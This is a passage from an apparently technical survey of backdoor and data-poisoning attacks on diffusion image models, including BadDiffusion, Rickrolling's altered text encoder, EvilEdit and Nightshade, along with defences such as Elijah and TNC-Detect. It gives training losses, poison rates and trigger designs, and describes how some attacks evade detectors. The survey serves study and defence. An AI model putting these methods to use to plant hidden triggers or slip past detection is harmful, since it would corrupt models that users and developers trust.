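Chou and colleagues train the model on two noising processes. Most training pictures go through the ordinary one, which ends in pure noise. The poisoned examples go through one that starts at the backdoor target and drifts towards an image r that carries the trigger:

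x_t = sqrt(ā_t) x_target + (1 − sqrt(ā_t)) r + sqrt(1 − ā_t) ε

When ā_t is 0.25, the weights are 0.5 for the target, 0.5 for r and about 0.87 for the noise. If a pixel is 0.8 in the target and −0.4 in r, and the noise draw is 0.5, the noisy value is 0.40 − 0.20 + 0.43 = 0.63. The ordinary process would give 0.83. By the last step, only r plus noise remains.

The image r is a clean training picture with the trigger pasted on. The clean picture varies between examples, so the trigger is the only part that reliably predicts the target.

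The denoiser also needs a different goal for poisoned examples. If it predicted only the noise, the sampler would have no reason to remove r. The loss for these examples therefore adds a share of r to the correct answer:

‖ε + k_t r − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², where k_t = sqrt(1 − ā_t) / (1 + sqrt(α_t))

At ā_t = 0.25, k_t is about 0.43, so the correct prediction for the pixel above is 0.5 + 0.43 × (−0.4), or about 0.33. Each sampling step therefore removes a little of r along with the noise, until only the target remains. Clean examples still use the ordinary loss.

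The attacker must control the training data, the loss and the noising process, which in practice means running the training. The victim's code needs no changes. Chou and colleagues describe a scenario in which a user downloads the finished model, checks that its FID is as good as advertised, and deploys it.

Chou and colleagues planted the backdoor by fine-tuning Google's public CIFAR-10 model for 50 passes over the data, though in some cases ten were enough. A poison rate of 5% worked for most combinations of trigger and target, but they needed 20% for a model that generates faces at 256 by 256 pixels. With half of the face pictures poisoned, the model's FID on clean noise was about 10% better than the original's. This comparison makes the attack look better than it is, because only the backdoored model had received extra training.

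### TrojDiff and the choice of baseline

*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) used a fairer baseline, a model fine-tuned for equally long on clean data. On CIFAR-10, the original model had an FID of 3.18, the clean fine-tuned model 4.60 and the backdoored models at most 4.80 on average. The often-quoted increase of 0.20 is therefore the effect of the backdoor alone. A user who compared a downloaded backdoored model with the original would see an increase of up to 1.62.

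TrojDiff can blend a whole picture into the noise instead of pasting on a small pattern. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty image at 40% strength:

x_t = sqrt(ā_t) x_target + sqrt(1 − ā_t) (0.4 δ + 0.6 ε)

Here δ is the trigger picture. At ā_t = 0.25, the weights are 0.5 for the target, 0.35 for the trigger and 0.52 for the noise. The paper also tests a white square in the corner as a trigger.

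The target can be a single image or a whole class of images. The success rate above 99% is for handwritten eights, a class the model had never been trained to draw. For horses, which are already in CIFAR-10, the success rate averaged 84.7%. Part of that shortfall comes from the classifier that judged the pictures, which recognized only 90% of real horses. When the target was a single picture of Mickey Mouse, the outputs were almost identical to it.

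TrojDiff's backdoor works only if the attacker runs a special sampler, a practical weakness that these scores don't reflect. Its denoiser learns to predict ε alone, so the sampler has to remove the trigger. BadDiffusion builds the same correction into the denoiser's weights, so the backdoor works with an ordinary sampler.

### VillanDiffusion's general form

BadDiffusion's correction has the wrong size for many of the faster samplers that people use. The three researchers behind it explain why in a later paper. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, write a backdoored noising process in a general form, shown here in simplified notation:

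x_t = a(t) x_target + c(t) r + b(t) ε

The schedules a, b and c set how much of the target, noise and trigger, respectively, is present at step t. BadDiffusion is the case where c(t) = 1 − sqrt(ā_t). Other schedules cover latent diffusion models and score-based models. Score-based models are an older, related type that adds noise without scaling down the image's pixel values.

From this form they derive how much of r the denoiser has to predict, which depends on the sampler. A deterministic sampler needs about twice the correction of one that adds fresh noise at every step (0.87 r instead of 0.43 r at ā_t = 0.25). A BadDiffusion model therefore removes only about half of the trigger when used with a deterministic sampler. (One sentence in the paper reports the matching experiment the other way round, apparently by mistake.) VillanDiffusion lets the attacker set the correction for either kind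 of sampler, but the attacker still has to guess which kind the victim will use.

On CIFAR-10, a poison rate of about 10% was enough for the attack to work with the deterministic samplers that Chou and colleagues tested. On face images, a 20% rate worked, but FID rose by 25% to 85%, which a careful user could notice. They expect longer training to reduce the damage. They also used captions as triggers in Stable Diffusion without changing its text encoder.

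### TooBad's lower poison rate

These attacks use triggers that a person picked, such as a stop sign. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) computes the trigger instead. Truong and Le observed that some triggers work much better than others under identical training. Adding an arbitrary pattern to the noise usually makes a clean model produce a faulty picture far from the target. They search for a pattern that already pushes the clean model's output towards the target, so backdoor training has less to change. They then train the model with VillanDiffusion's noising process.

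The search took about five minutes, compared with roughly two hours for 50 passes of backdoor training. On CIFAR-10, with a picture of a hat as the target, the attack success rates were:

| Poison rate | Poisoned images out of 50,000 | VillanDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 500 | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 38% | 98% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 96% | 99% |

At a poison rate of 0.5%, or 250 images, Truong and Le report a success rate above 85% for the hat, 83% for a cat and 81% for a stop sign. They say earlier attacks typically needed a poison rate of 10%. Chou and colleagues had found 5% enough for BadDiffusion, but they judged success by the average error against the target, not by how many images matched it. TooBad reduces the required poison rate much less on score-based models, where it needed 30% to succeed 84% of the time.

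In TooBad's scenario, the attacker fine-tunes the model and uploads it, so they could poison half of the data as easily as a small part. Truong and Le argue that a low poison rate makes the risk realistic because attackers can usually poison only a small part of a dataset, but that limit applies to attackers who only contribute pictures to someone else's training set. Contributing pictures would not be enough here, because a developer's ordinary training code would never apply the altered noising process to those 250 pictures. The practical gains from a low poison rate are shorter training and less damage to ordinary outputs. At a 5% poison rate, TooBad was nearly always successful after three to five passes over the data.

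### Control of the starting noise

A noise trigger works only if someone adds it to the starting noise. When a victim runs a downloaded model, the victim's computer generates that noise, and the attacker has no access to it. Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) conclude in *TEMPO-Diffusion* that such attacks "have little practical value", however well the trigger is hidden.

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023), a defence described below, tries to answer this with a scenario in which a start-up builds a paid image service on a backdoored model and an attacker then makes the service produce illegal pictures. But a customer could do this only if the service accepted a full array of starting noise. A seed number wouldn't be enough, because the service would still generate the noise itself.

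The objection is weaker for tools that repair or edit pictures. Chou and colleagues tested BadDiffusion on damaged images and found that the model produced the target whenever the image contained the trigger. Anyone who can upload a picture to such a tool can supply the trigger. The objection doesn't apply to watermarking, a benign use that the VillanDiffusion paper mentions. A developer who plants a trigger can run a suspected copy of the model on the trigger and see whether the target appears.

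### Models that spoil training data

Aiken and colleagues avoid the problem by attacking people who use a diffusion model to make training data. For example, a victim who needs more pictures of traffic signs downloads a model specialized for generating them. Some of its outputs contain a small mark, even though no one adds a trigger. A classifier trained on those outputs learns to associate the mark with a particular class, and the attacker can later fool the classifier with an image that contains the mark.

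The attacker trains the model with a trigger in the noise, but only within a limited range of denoising steps. Noisy images with the trigger lead to marked pictures for one victim class, chosen by the attacker, and to normal pictures for every other class. When the victim later generates images of that class from ordinary noise, some of them carry the mark. On German traffic signs, a 4 by 4 pixel trigger produced marked pictures about 15% of the time and an 8 by 8 trigger about 1%, presumably because random noise resembles a small pattern more often than a large one.

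Aiken and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, on the German signs and on CALISA, their new collection of Canadian and US signs. The models filled in the center of existing pictures. In the main experiments, 3% to 29% of the victim-class outputs carried the mark, a magenta square, while almost no other outputs did.

They then trained classifiers on the generated pictures. In the "all-to-one" version, a request for the victim class sometimes returns a marked picture of a different class, and the classifier should learn to label anything with the mark as the victim class. In the "same-class" version, the marked pictures really do show the victim class, so their labels are correct. The table gives the share of marked test pictures that the classifier assigned to the attacker's class:

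| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | German signs | CALISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original sampler | 11.6% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| All-to-one, original sampler | 95.0% | 98.5% | 86.9% |
| All-to-one, DDIM | 69.4% | 79.0% | 96.5% |
| Same-class, original sampler | 96.5% | 28.4% | 64.4% |
| Same-class, DDIM | 49.2% | 17.6% | 28.6% |

The all-to-one attack lowered accuracy on unmarked pictures by at most 1.3 percentage points with the original sampler and 4.7 with DDIM. But it is the easier version to notice, because a folder of supposed stop signs contains other signs with magenta squares on them. The researchers chose magenta so that a program could count the marks. They write that a real attacker could use a subtler mark, but their results don't show how well one would survive.

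A third version was supposed to make the classifier confuse one chosen class with another and ignore the mark everywhere else, but it failed because the mark also changed the predictions for other classes. Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't yet suitable for such narrow attacks.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, target the same kind of victim without a noise trigger. They add a faint pattern to every training picture of one class, leave the labels correct, and train a diffusion model on the result. The model learns the pattern as part of what that class looks like and reproduces it in new pictures. A classifier trained on an equal mixture of real and generated pictures then links the pattern to the class.

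With CIFAR-10 models trained from scratch, the attack success rate ranged from 63% to 99.6%, depending on the pattern. It was highest for a broad, simple pattern and lower for finely detailed ones. The classifiers reached about 94% accuracy on clean pictures, slightly more than one trained only on the clean real data, so the victim would see no drop in accuracy.

The attack weakens when the attacker controls less of the data. When only half of the chosen class carried the pattern, the success rate fell from 99.6% to 76% for the simple pattern and from 72% to 14% for another. The model had seen the class both with and without the pattern and reproduced the pattern less consistently.

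Stable Diffusion was also hard to backdoor. When Lu and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train version 1.5 on pictures with a detailed pattern, the attack's success rate was 2.5%, and the model's image quality collapsed. The image encoder had blurred the pattern, and denoising tended to smooth away the rest. They raised the rate to 46.5% by designing a pattern that survives blurring and adding loss terms that keep marked and clean pictures apart, while the simple pattern reached 63.7%. Fine-tuning took about an hour, so the attack is less successful but much faster than training from scratch.

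### What each attack needs from the victim

| Attack | What the attacker controls in training | What has to happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Data, loss and noising process | Someone puts the trigger in the noise or in a picture to be repaired |
| TrojDiff | Data and noising process | Someone puts the trigger in the noise and runs the attacker's sampler |
| VillanDiffusion and TooBad | Data, loss and noising process | Someone puts the trigger in the noise and runs a suitable ordinary sampler |
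| TEMPO-Diffusion | Data, loss and noising process | The victim trains a classifier on the outputs, and the attacker shows it the mark |
| Data-Chain Backdoor | Data, and also the loss when fine-tuning Stable Diffusion | The same |

In both attacks on training data, the attacker needs to control something the classifier sees instead of the noise. This is much easier for a camera that reads road signs, since anyone can put a sticker on a sign. Both attacks still require the victim to use an untrusted model. A team that generates its data with weights from a publisher it trusts, and checks that the file is unaltered, avoids the published versions of all six attacks.

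That advice is easier to follow for Stable Diffusion than for a model that draws Canadian road signs, which may exist only as a stranger's upload. Retraining the downloaded model may not help, because An and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning did not remove the backdoors they studied. A backdoor can therefore persist in models that honest people derive from the altered one.

### Recovering the trigger

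Someone who downloads a model can check it for a backdoor before using it. Elijah does this by trigger inversion, searching for a pattern that affects the model as a trigger would. All three creators of BadDiffusion helped develop Elijah.

Elijah relies on a side effect of these attacks. The trigger shifts the average of the starting noise, and the denoiser has to carry a related shift from one step to the next until it reaches the target. An and colleagues look for a pattern τ that produces such a shift at the first denoising step:

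minimize over τ: ‖ E[ε_θ(ε + τ, T)] − λτ ‖

Here T is the noisiest step. They set λ to 0.5 for models like Ho and colleagues', which matches BadDiffusion's loss because k_t is about 0.5 at step T. The search needs no training pictures or knowledge of the target.

Elijah then generates pictures from noise with τ added and measures the average distance between pairs. If τ has activated a backdoor that always gives the same picture, the distance is close to zero. Elijah also measures how noisy the pictures are, since a false trigger usually makes a clean model produce noisy ones. The tester can set the thresholds using clean models alone, for example so that 5% of them are wrongly flagged.

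To remove a backdoor, Elijah retrains the model until it responds to noise with τ the same way a frozen copy responds to noise without it. Retraining with images the model had generated worked about as well as using 10% of the real training data. An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, covering three attacks (BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion). They report detection rates close to 100% and a reduction of the backdoors' effect almost to zero.

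Truong and Le obtained a very different result. In their tests, Elijah detected only 15% of VillanDiffusion models. TERD, a newer trigger-inversion method, detected 86%, and PureDiffusion, Truong and Le's own earlier defence from *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025), detected all of them. None of the three detected any models altered with TooBad or with UIBDiffusion, another attack with a nearly invisible trigger. Truong and Le attribute TooBad's result to limits on the trigger's strength and extent, which keep the altered noise close to ordinary noise. Without those limits, the defences found some or all of the backdoors.

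The table behind these figures gives the defences an accuracy of 0% on TooBad as well as a detection rate of 0%. The two figures can't both come from an ordinary test on clean and backdoored models, because a detector that never flagged a model would still be right about every clean one. The detection rates are more meaningful, but nobody outside the team has confirmed them yet.

TEMPO-Diffusion evades Elijah less completely. With Elijah's usual λ of 0.5, Aiken and colleagues recovered a useful trigger in none of 15 attempts on CIFAR-10, but in all 15 on the German signs and in 12 of 15 on CALISA. They counted a trigger as useful if it made marked pictures more common than ordinary noise did. Their case against Elijah is therefore mostly about effort, because a defender who doesn't know the victim class has to repeat the search for every class and inspect the pictures. One round on the 43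 classes of German signs, with 512 pictures for each, produces about 22,000 pictures, which is tedious for a person to inspect but feasible for a company that makes safety equipment.

### Checking the noise and the outputs

An operator can also check the starting noise, and Aiken and colleagues describe two methods for doing so. DisDet compares the noise statistically with clean noise, and SpecDet checks its frequencies for local irregularities. A strong trigger should be easy to find this way. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and if a trigger raises 300 of them by 1, the average of those 300 is about 17 standard errors too high. Weaker triggers are harder to find, and a check on the noise misses a trigger inside an uploaded picture. These methods also can't detect TEMPO-Diffusion, because the victim generates the marked pictures from ordinary noise.

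Other methods compare the outputs. UFID generates several pictures and raises an alarm if they are too similar. Diff-Cleanse uses the loss of variety to find a backdoor, then cuts out the parts of the network that carry it. Both suit attacks that always produce the same picture. TEMPO-Diffusion marks many different pictures, so Aiken and colleagues expected both methods to fail against it. Their reasoning is plausible, but they did not test it.

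Chou and colleagues accidentally found a simpler countermeasure, which is to limit pixel values to the normal range from −1 to 1 at each sampling step. This disabled BadDiffusion with the original sampler and left ordinary pictures about as good as before. With VillanDiffusion and deterministic samplers, the backdoor usually survived and ordinary pictures got worse.

A Data-Chain Backdoor model has no noise trigger for these methods to find. Lu and colleagues instead tested two defences on the finished classifiers. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the classifier output that label, and it flags the label if the pattern is unusually small. It did not flag the classifiers. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, but no amount of pruning removed the backdoor while keeping the classifier accurate.

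## Rickrolling the Artist: a backdoor in the text encoder

BadDiffusion's trigger has to be in the starting noise, which most users never touch. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) puts the trigger in the prompt instead. In its main example, replacing one Latin "o" with a Cyrillic "о" in a prompt for boats on a lake makes Stable Diffusion draw the singer Rick Astley. The two letters look the same on screen, but a computer stores them as different characters. The title refers to an internet prank in which a link unexpectedly opens one of Astley's music videos.

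The backdoor is in the text encoder. When a prompt contains the trigger, the encoder produces almost the same embedding as it would for a different prompt that the attacker chose.

### A teacher and a student

Struppek and colleagues start with two identical copies of Stable Diffusion's CLIP text encoder. One copy, the teacher τ, never changes. The other, the student τ′, becomes the backdoored encoder. The first part of the loss plants the backdoor:

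L_backdoor = E[ −cos( τ(y_target), τ′(v ⊕ s) ) ]

Here v is an ordinary prompt, v ⊕ s is the same prompt with the trigger s inserted, and y_target is the attacker's chosen prompt. The second part keeps the student close to the teacher on a separate batch of ordinary prompts w:

L_utility = E[ −cos( τ(w), τ′(w) ) ]

The total loss is L_utility + β L_backdoor, with β set to 0.1. Suppose the student matches the teacher exactly on ordinary prompts, and its encoding of a triggered prompt has a similarity of 0.3 to the target. The loss is −1 − 0.03 = −1.03. If training raises that similarity to 0.9 and lowers the match on ordinary prompts to 0.98, the loss falls to −1.07. The method therefore trades a little accuracy on ordinary prompts for a working backdoor. LEAF, the defence against altered characters, trains an encoder in much the same way, but it moves the encoding of an altered prompt back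 towards the prompt's original meaning.

The attack has two versions. In the first, a fixed target prompt replaces whatever the user typed. In the second, the teacher receives the user's prompt with one word replaced by an attribute, such as "black and white photo", so the picture keeps its subject and changes only in style or detail.

Neither version uses any images. The standard fixed-prompt run needed 12,800 ordinary prompts and 3,200 triggered ones, all made from a public collection of captions. Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single V100 graphics card.

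In the appendix to the 2023 conference version, Struppek and colleagues report averages for five encoders, each with a different target prompt. Similarity between the triggered prompts and the target was 0.89, compared with 0.22 for the clean encoder. Ordinary prompts kept a similarity of 0.98 to their original encodings, and FID rose only from 17.05 to 17.54. Without the utility loss, similarity to the target rose to 0.99, but similarity on ordinary prompts fell to 0.27 and FID rose to about 155. Results were good for any value of β, which balances the two losses, from 0.05 to 1.

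"Rickrolling the Artist" reported no attack success rate because the researchers thought the outcome was too qualitative to judge as a yes or no. Instead, they used CLIP to compare the triggered images with the target prompt. The score was 0.308, about the same as the 0.303 for images the clean model generated directly from target prompts.

One encoder could hold 32 backdoors, each with its own trigger character. With that many fixed-prompt backdoors, the triggered encodings were less consistent, but the images still followed the target prompts. A single trigger character didn't always remove every part of the user's original prompt. The attribute version had trouble changing the appearance of celebrities.

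### What the attacker needs from the victim

The attacker does not need to change the image model, because the denoiser receives the prompt only as an encoding. If the encoding describes Rick Astley, the denoiser draws him as if the user had typed his name. The same altered encoder also worked in an image search engine, where queries containing the trigger returned pictures close to the attacker's targets.

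The victim has to install the altered encoder. Struppek and colleagues suggest an attacker could publish it under a web address or account name that resembles a trusted one. Most applications use the encoder as it is, so the backdoor usually doesn't have to survive further training.

Someone also has to put the trigger in a prompt. An attacker with a private copy of Stable Diffusion gains nothing from this, since they could type the target prompt themselves. The attack makes more sense against other people, for example through a website that suggests improved prompts and adds the trigger to them. It could also hide a forbidden request from a service that checks the wording of prompts, although a filter on the finished image might still catch it.

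A program can scan prompts for unexpected alphabets, but Struppek and colleagues also used emojis and ordinary words as triggers. They also used the method protectively, by mapping words associated with nudity to an empty string. This suppressed explicit pictures for those words, but a prompt about taking a shower could still produce them.

### Backdoors in the denoiser, attention weights and personalization files

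In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the denoiser and left the text encoder unchanged. Their attack, BadT2I, can add a patch to the picture, replace one object with another or impose a style. The usual trigger is an invisible character.

To turn dogs into cats, they take pictures of cats, change "cat" to "dog" in the captions and add the trigger. The denoiser then learns to make the prediction that a frozen copy makes with the true caption:

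‖ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y_dog ⊕ s)) − ε_frozen(z_t, t, τ(y_cat))‖²

A second loss term keeps the two models' predictions similar on captions without the trigger. The object attack needed 500 captioned pictures, 250 of each animal. The resulting backdoor also turned a "puppy" into a kitten, although "puppy" never appeared in the training captions.

Patch backdoors were the easiest to plant, succeeding 89% to 99% of the time after 2,000 training steps, which took under two hours on four A100 GPUs. Object and style changes needed 8,000 steps and succeeded 60% to 76% of the time. FID on ordinary prompts changed by less than 0.5. A patch backdoor also survived 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. It disappeared quickly when the fine-tuning captions included the trigger at its usual position, but a defender would have to know the trigger to do that.

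Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, skip training altogether. Each cross-attention layer multiplies the token encodings by two matrices to get its keys and values. EvilEdit changes these matrices so that

W′ c_trigger ≈ W c_target

where c is the encoding of a phrase, W the original matrix and W′ the edited one. With "beautiful dog" as the trigger and "zebra" as the target, the layer produces keys and values for a zebra when the prompt mentions a beautiful dog. The edit affects 2.2% of the model's parameters and takes about a second. *REDEditing* (2025) builds on the idea and adds a constraint that limits damage to unrelated concepts. *STEDiff*, by contrast, looks for savings in attacks that still fine-tune the model, which it describes as demanding in time and memory.

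An attacker can also use personalization, either by fine-tuning a model with DreamBooth on a few misleading pictures or by training a Textual Inversion pseudo-word that produces pictures that don't match its description. A pseudo-word is the least intrusive of these backdoors, because prompts without it produce exactly the same pictures as before. But it works only if the victim downloads the file and uses the word.

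*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared these attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5. The last three columns of the table give its measurements. LPIPS measures how much pictures from ordinary prompts differ from those of the unaltered model. The unaltered model had an FID of 24.49.

| Attack | What it alters | Training data | Success rate | FID | LPIPS |
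|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | Prompts only | 97.6% | 24.81 | 0.18 |
| BadT2I | Denoiser | Captioned pictures | 53.6% | 24.43 | 0.23 |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention matrices | None | 100% | 24.21 | 0.19 |
| Personalization | Pseudo-word or model weights | A few pictures | 74.5% | 24.43 | 0.47 |

The attacks have nearly the same FID scores, but their LPIPS scores show that they change ordinary pictures by quite different amounts. The high LPIPS for personalization suggests that Chen and colleagues tested a version that fine-tunes the weights, since an attack that only adds a pseudo-word would score zero.

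BadT2I's success rate is lower here than in Zhai and colleagues' own tests, which may partly reflect how each group measured success. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each kind of backdoor, while Struppek and colleagues used CLIP. BackdoorDM, the 2025 benchmark, is meant to make such results comparable. It distinguishes three types of attack and five types of target, including replaced objects, changed styles and inserted patches, and uses GPT-4o to score the images. GPT-4o can score all these targets without a new classifier for each, but its mistakes then affect every comparison.

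### Triggers defined by meaning

Chen and colleagues' own attack, SemBD, uses a scene as its trigger instead of a fixed word. The scene has a subject, an action, an object and a place, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. Any wording of that scene should activate the backdoor.

Like EvilEdit, SemBD edits the key and value matrices, but it does so by training for 800 steps on 11 paraphrases of the scene. For each matrix, it minimizes

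‖W′ c_trigger − W c_target‖² + 0.5 ‖W′ c_part − W c_part‖²

The second term uses fragments of the trigger prompts to keep the model's behaviour unchanged when the scene is incomplete. Adding this term reduced the share of incomplete prompts that activated the backdoor in Stable Diffusion v1.5 from 78% to 3%.

GPT-5 wrote 100 new paraphrases, and all of them activated the backdoor. The trigger was less exact than the 3% suggests. In a second test, prompts that left out only the place activated the backdoor 18% of the time. In the larger SDXL model, the rate was 30% when the place was missing and 38% when the subject was missing.

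This kind of trigger removes one of Rickrolling's practical difficulties, because a user can activate it without copying a strange character or visiting a malicious website. The attacker still has to choose a scene that people will describe often enough to activate the backdoor, but not so often that users notice the wrong pictures.

### Drift in prompts without a trigger

Struppek and colleagues' average results suggest that ordinary prompts work as before. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) tests the prompts a backdoor is most likely to disrupt, which are those close in meaning to its target.

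One backdoor planted with Rickrolling makes pictures black and white when the prompt contains a trigger. When a prompt without the trigger asked for a black-and-white picture in plain words, the altered model sometimes drew it in colour.

Chen and Zhu wrote 120 prompts that combined 20 subjects with six phrases such as "grayscale photo", and 120 control prompts with neutral phrases. They measured the drift of each prompt y as

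drift(y) = 1 − cos( τ(y), τ′(y) )

Average drift was 9.4 times as large for the black-and-white prompts as for the controls. The ratio was 3.2 for a backdoor that blurs pictures and 1.5 for one that adds a dog. The black-and-white backdoor also significantly reduced how well the pictures matched their prompts (p < 0.001), but the dog backdoor had no significant effect (p = 0.83). Among the worst 1% of prompts, the match fell slightly more for unrelated prompts than for dog-related ones, so the figures give little support to Chen and Zhu's argument that the dog backdoor still caused severe failures in the worst cases.

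Their explanation is geometric. Write the change in a prompt's encoding as Δ(y) = τ′(y) − τ(y). For a prompt a small distance δ from the target y_0,

Δ(y_0 + δ) ≈ Δ(y_0) + J δ

where J describes how quickly the change grows with distance from the target. The utility loss holds the target roughly in place, while the backdoor loss pulls many unrelated triggered prompts towards it. The surrounding region stretches, mostly along a few directions, and ordinary prompts in that region move with it.

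Standard tests miss this because they average over captions on every subject. If 1% of captions mention black-and-white pictures and each loses 0.10 in CLIP score, the average falls by only 0.001. So Struppek and colleagues' similarity of 0.98 can be correct, and the model can behave normally on the average prompt without a trigger, while it fails badly on a small group of such prompts.

Chen and Zhu also fine-tuned a clean encoder harmlessly for comparison, but they tested it on general prompts, so their results don't show how much harmless fine-tuning would damage the encoder's handling of black-and-white prompts. An attacker could probably reduce the drift by adding such prompts to the utility loss.

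The backdoor's location also matters. A black-and-white backdoor made with Textual Inversion, which doesn't change the encoder's weights, had little effect on the same kind of prompts. Chen and Zhu argue that only disabling the trigger would leave the drift in place, because it wouldn't restore the encodings of other prompts.

### Detecting a triggered prompt

Most defences check each prompt as the model runs. T2IShield examines the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each token affects each part of the picture. A trigger that controls the whole picture tends to make these maps unusually alike. Here, UFID slightly alters the prompt and again checks whether the resulting pictures are suspiciously similar.

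NaviT2I, introduced by Zhai (2025) in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation*, masks parts of the prompt and measures how the denoiser's neuron activity changes in the first denoising step. Masking a trigger usually causes a different change from masking an ordinary word, although the difference is smaller for BadT2I and EvilEdit.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, follow the noise predictions over time instead. Their detector, TNC-Detect, computes the mean squared difference between the predictions at neighbouring steps:

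TNC_t = MSE( ε_t, ε_(t−1) )

This value varies fairly little between ordinary prompts, but a trigger can make it jump suddenly as the model shifts towards the attacker's target. The tester runs 500 clean prompts to find the value's average μ_t and standard deviation σ_t at each step, then flags any prompt whose value exceeds μ_t + k_t σ_t. If μ_t is 0.010, σ_t is 0.001 and k_t is 4, the limit is 0.014. The multiplier k_t ranges from 2.5 at the noisiest steps to 6 at the steadiest, where a lower limit would cause too many false alarms.

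This is a grey-box method, so a company would have to agree to give an auditor its noise predictions.

Wang and colleagues tested the detectors on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The table gives the share of prompts, with and without triggers, that each detector classified correctly. The average also includes a version of BadT2I with a longer trigger.

| Detector | BadT2I | EvilEdit | VillanDiffusion | DreamBooth backdoor | Average |
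|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, better version | 50.9% | 49.1% | 72.4% | 59.1% | 56.5% |
| UFID | 50.9% | 54.2% | 91.9% | 66.7% | 64.5% |
| NaviT2I | 91.4% | 63.4% | 93.9% | 52.7% | 75.1% |
| TNC-Detect | 93.8% | 74.4% | 96.2% | 74.9% | 86.1% |

VillanDiffusion is easy to detect because the pictures its trigger produces are nearly identical. The DreamBooth backdoor mostly disturbs the middle and later denoising steps, and NaviT2I checks only the first step. TNC-Detect needed about eight steps per prompt, roughly as many as NaviT2I, while UFID needed 200 because it generates four pictures.

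Accuracy was lower on newer models. TNC-Detect averaged 78.5% on SDXL and 81.1% on Stable Diffusion 3, where Wang and colleagues tested only BadT2I. NaviT2I fell to 51.2% on Stable Diffusion 3, close to guessing. TNC-Detect also needs a separate baseline for each strength of classifier-free guidance, because that setting affects the noise predictions.

None of these tests included Rickrolling, but those by Chen and colleagues did. The older detectors flagged between 68% and 84% of Rickrolling's triggered prompts but did much worse against SemBD. NaviT2I flagged 12% of SemBD's triggered prompts, barely more than the 10% it flagged on an unaltered model, and the two versions of T2IShield flagged 26% and 2%. SemBD evades T2IShield largely because its target picture has several objects, which spreads out the attention. When Chen and colleagues used a target with only one object, T2IShield flagged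 at least 98%. They didn't test TNC-Detect.

Chen and colleagues report that NaviT2I caught every triggered prompt when tested on personalization backdoors, while Wang and colleagues found it little better than guessing. The two groups may have tested different kinds of personalization, so neither result is a reliable guide to how well NaviT2I detects personalization backdoors in general.

### Removing the backdoor

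Wang and colleagues also use the flagged steps to repair the model. A language model expands one suspicious prompt into 100 variants, and a separate reference model draws what each should look like. They fine-tune the backdoored model only on the denoising steps where the anomaly appeared. This took about three minutes on an A100 and lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 85% to 1.5%, with almost no change in FID on ordinary prompts.

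Deleting the trigger can be a poor repair. UCE, a method for erasing concepts, reduced EvilEdit's success rate to 0.6%, but FID on ordinary prompts rose from 36 to 112. EvilEdit had overwritten the meaning of "beautiful dog" with a zebra, and UCE erased the zebra without restoring the dog. Wang and colleagues' method uses reference pictures to help the model relearn the dog.

Their repair tests didn't cover a backdoor in the text encoder, but Rickrolling has a simpler remedy. The victim can replace the poisoned encoder with the original CLIP encoder, which is public. This is enough because the attack never changes the denoiser.

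## Nightshade: poisoning a concept through training data alone

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) needed fewer than 100 altered pictures to change what Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) draws for a chosen word. Earlier poisoning attacks usually had to alter close to 20% of the training set, which seems impractical for a model trained on billions of images. Unlike backdoors such as BadDiffusion and Rickrolling, the attack doesn't require control of the training or the finished weights. The attacker only posts pictures online, and can't be sure that any developer will collect them.

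The same team had built Glaze, which protects an individual artist's style. Nightshade is meant to damage the model itself, to penalize developers who ignore artists' requests not to collect their work.

### How few pictures show any one thing

A poisoned picture of a dog competes mostly with clean pictures of dogs, and a dataset of billions of pictures may contain fewer of those than its size suggests. Shan and colleagues call this scarcity of pictures per concept "concept sparsity". They counted the words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, which has about 600 million pictures. More than 92% of the words each appeared in the captions of fewer than 240,000 pictures, or 0.04% of the total. When they also counted captions with a related meaning, more than 92% of concepts were still linked to less than 0.2% of the pictures.

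### A dog picture with a cat's features

Suppose the attacker wants the word "dog" to produce cats. The crude way is to caption cat pictures as dogs, but anyone who looks at the pairs will notice. Nightshade keeps real dog pictures with honest captions and changes how a model encodes the pictures:

1. Choose captions that express the concept "dog" strongly, together with their pictures.
2. Generate a typical cat picture with an image model.
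3. Perturb each dog picture x until its features resemble those of the cat picture:

minimize D( F(x + δ), F(x_cat) ), subject to LPIPS(x + δ, x) ≤ 0.07

F is the image encoder and D measures the distance between two sets of features. This is close to PhotoGuard's encoder attack, but the target is a cat instead of a grey image, and Glaze's measure of visible change replaces the fixed limit on each colour value. A person still sees a dog, but the denoiser trains on the encoded version, which resembles a cat, and learns to connect it with the word "dog".

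The attack uses generated cat pictures because image models produce fairly standard cats. Photographs of cats vary in pose, breed and background, so they would shift the poisoned pictures in different directions, and their effects would partly cancel out.

### Poison counts and training settings

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on four models. They trained one latent diffusion model from scratch on 1 million captioned pictures. The other three (Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd) were pre-trained, and they trained these further on 100,000 new clean pictures plus the poisoned ones. On SDXL, the attack success rate, as judged by CLIP, was 85% with 100 poisoned pictures and 96% with 200.

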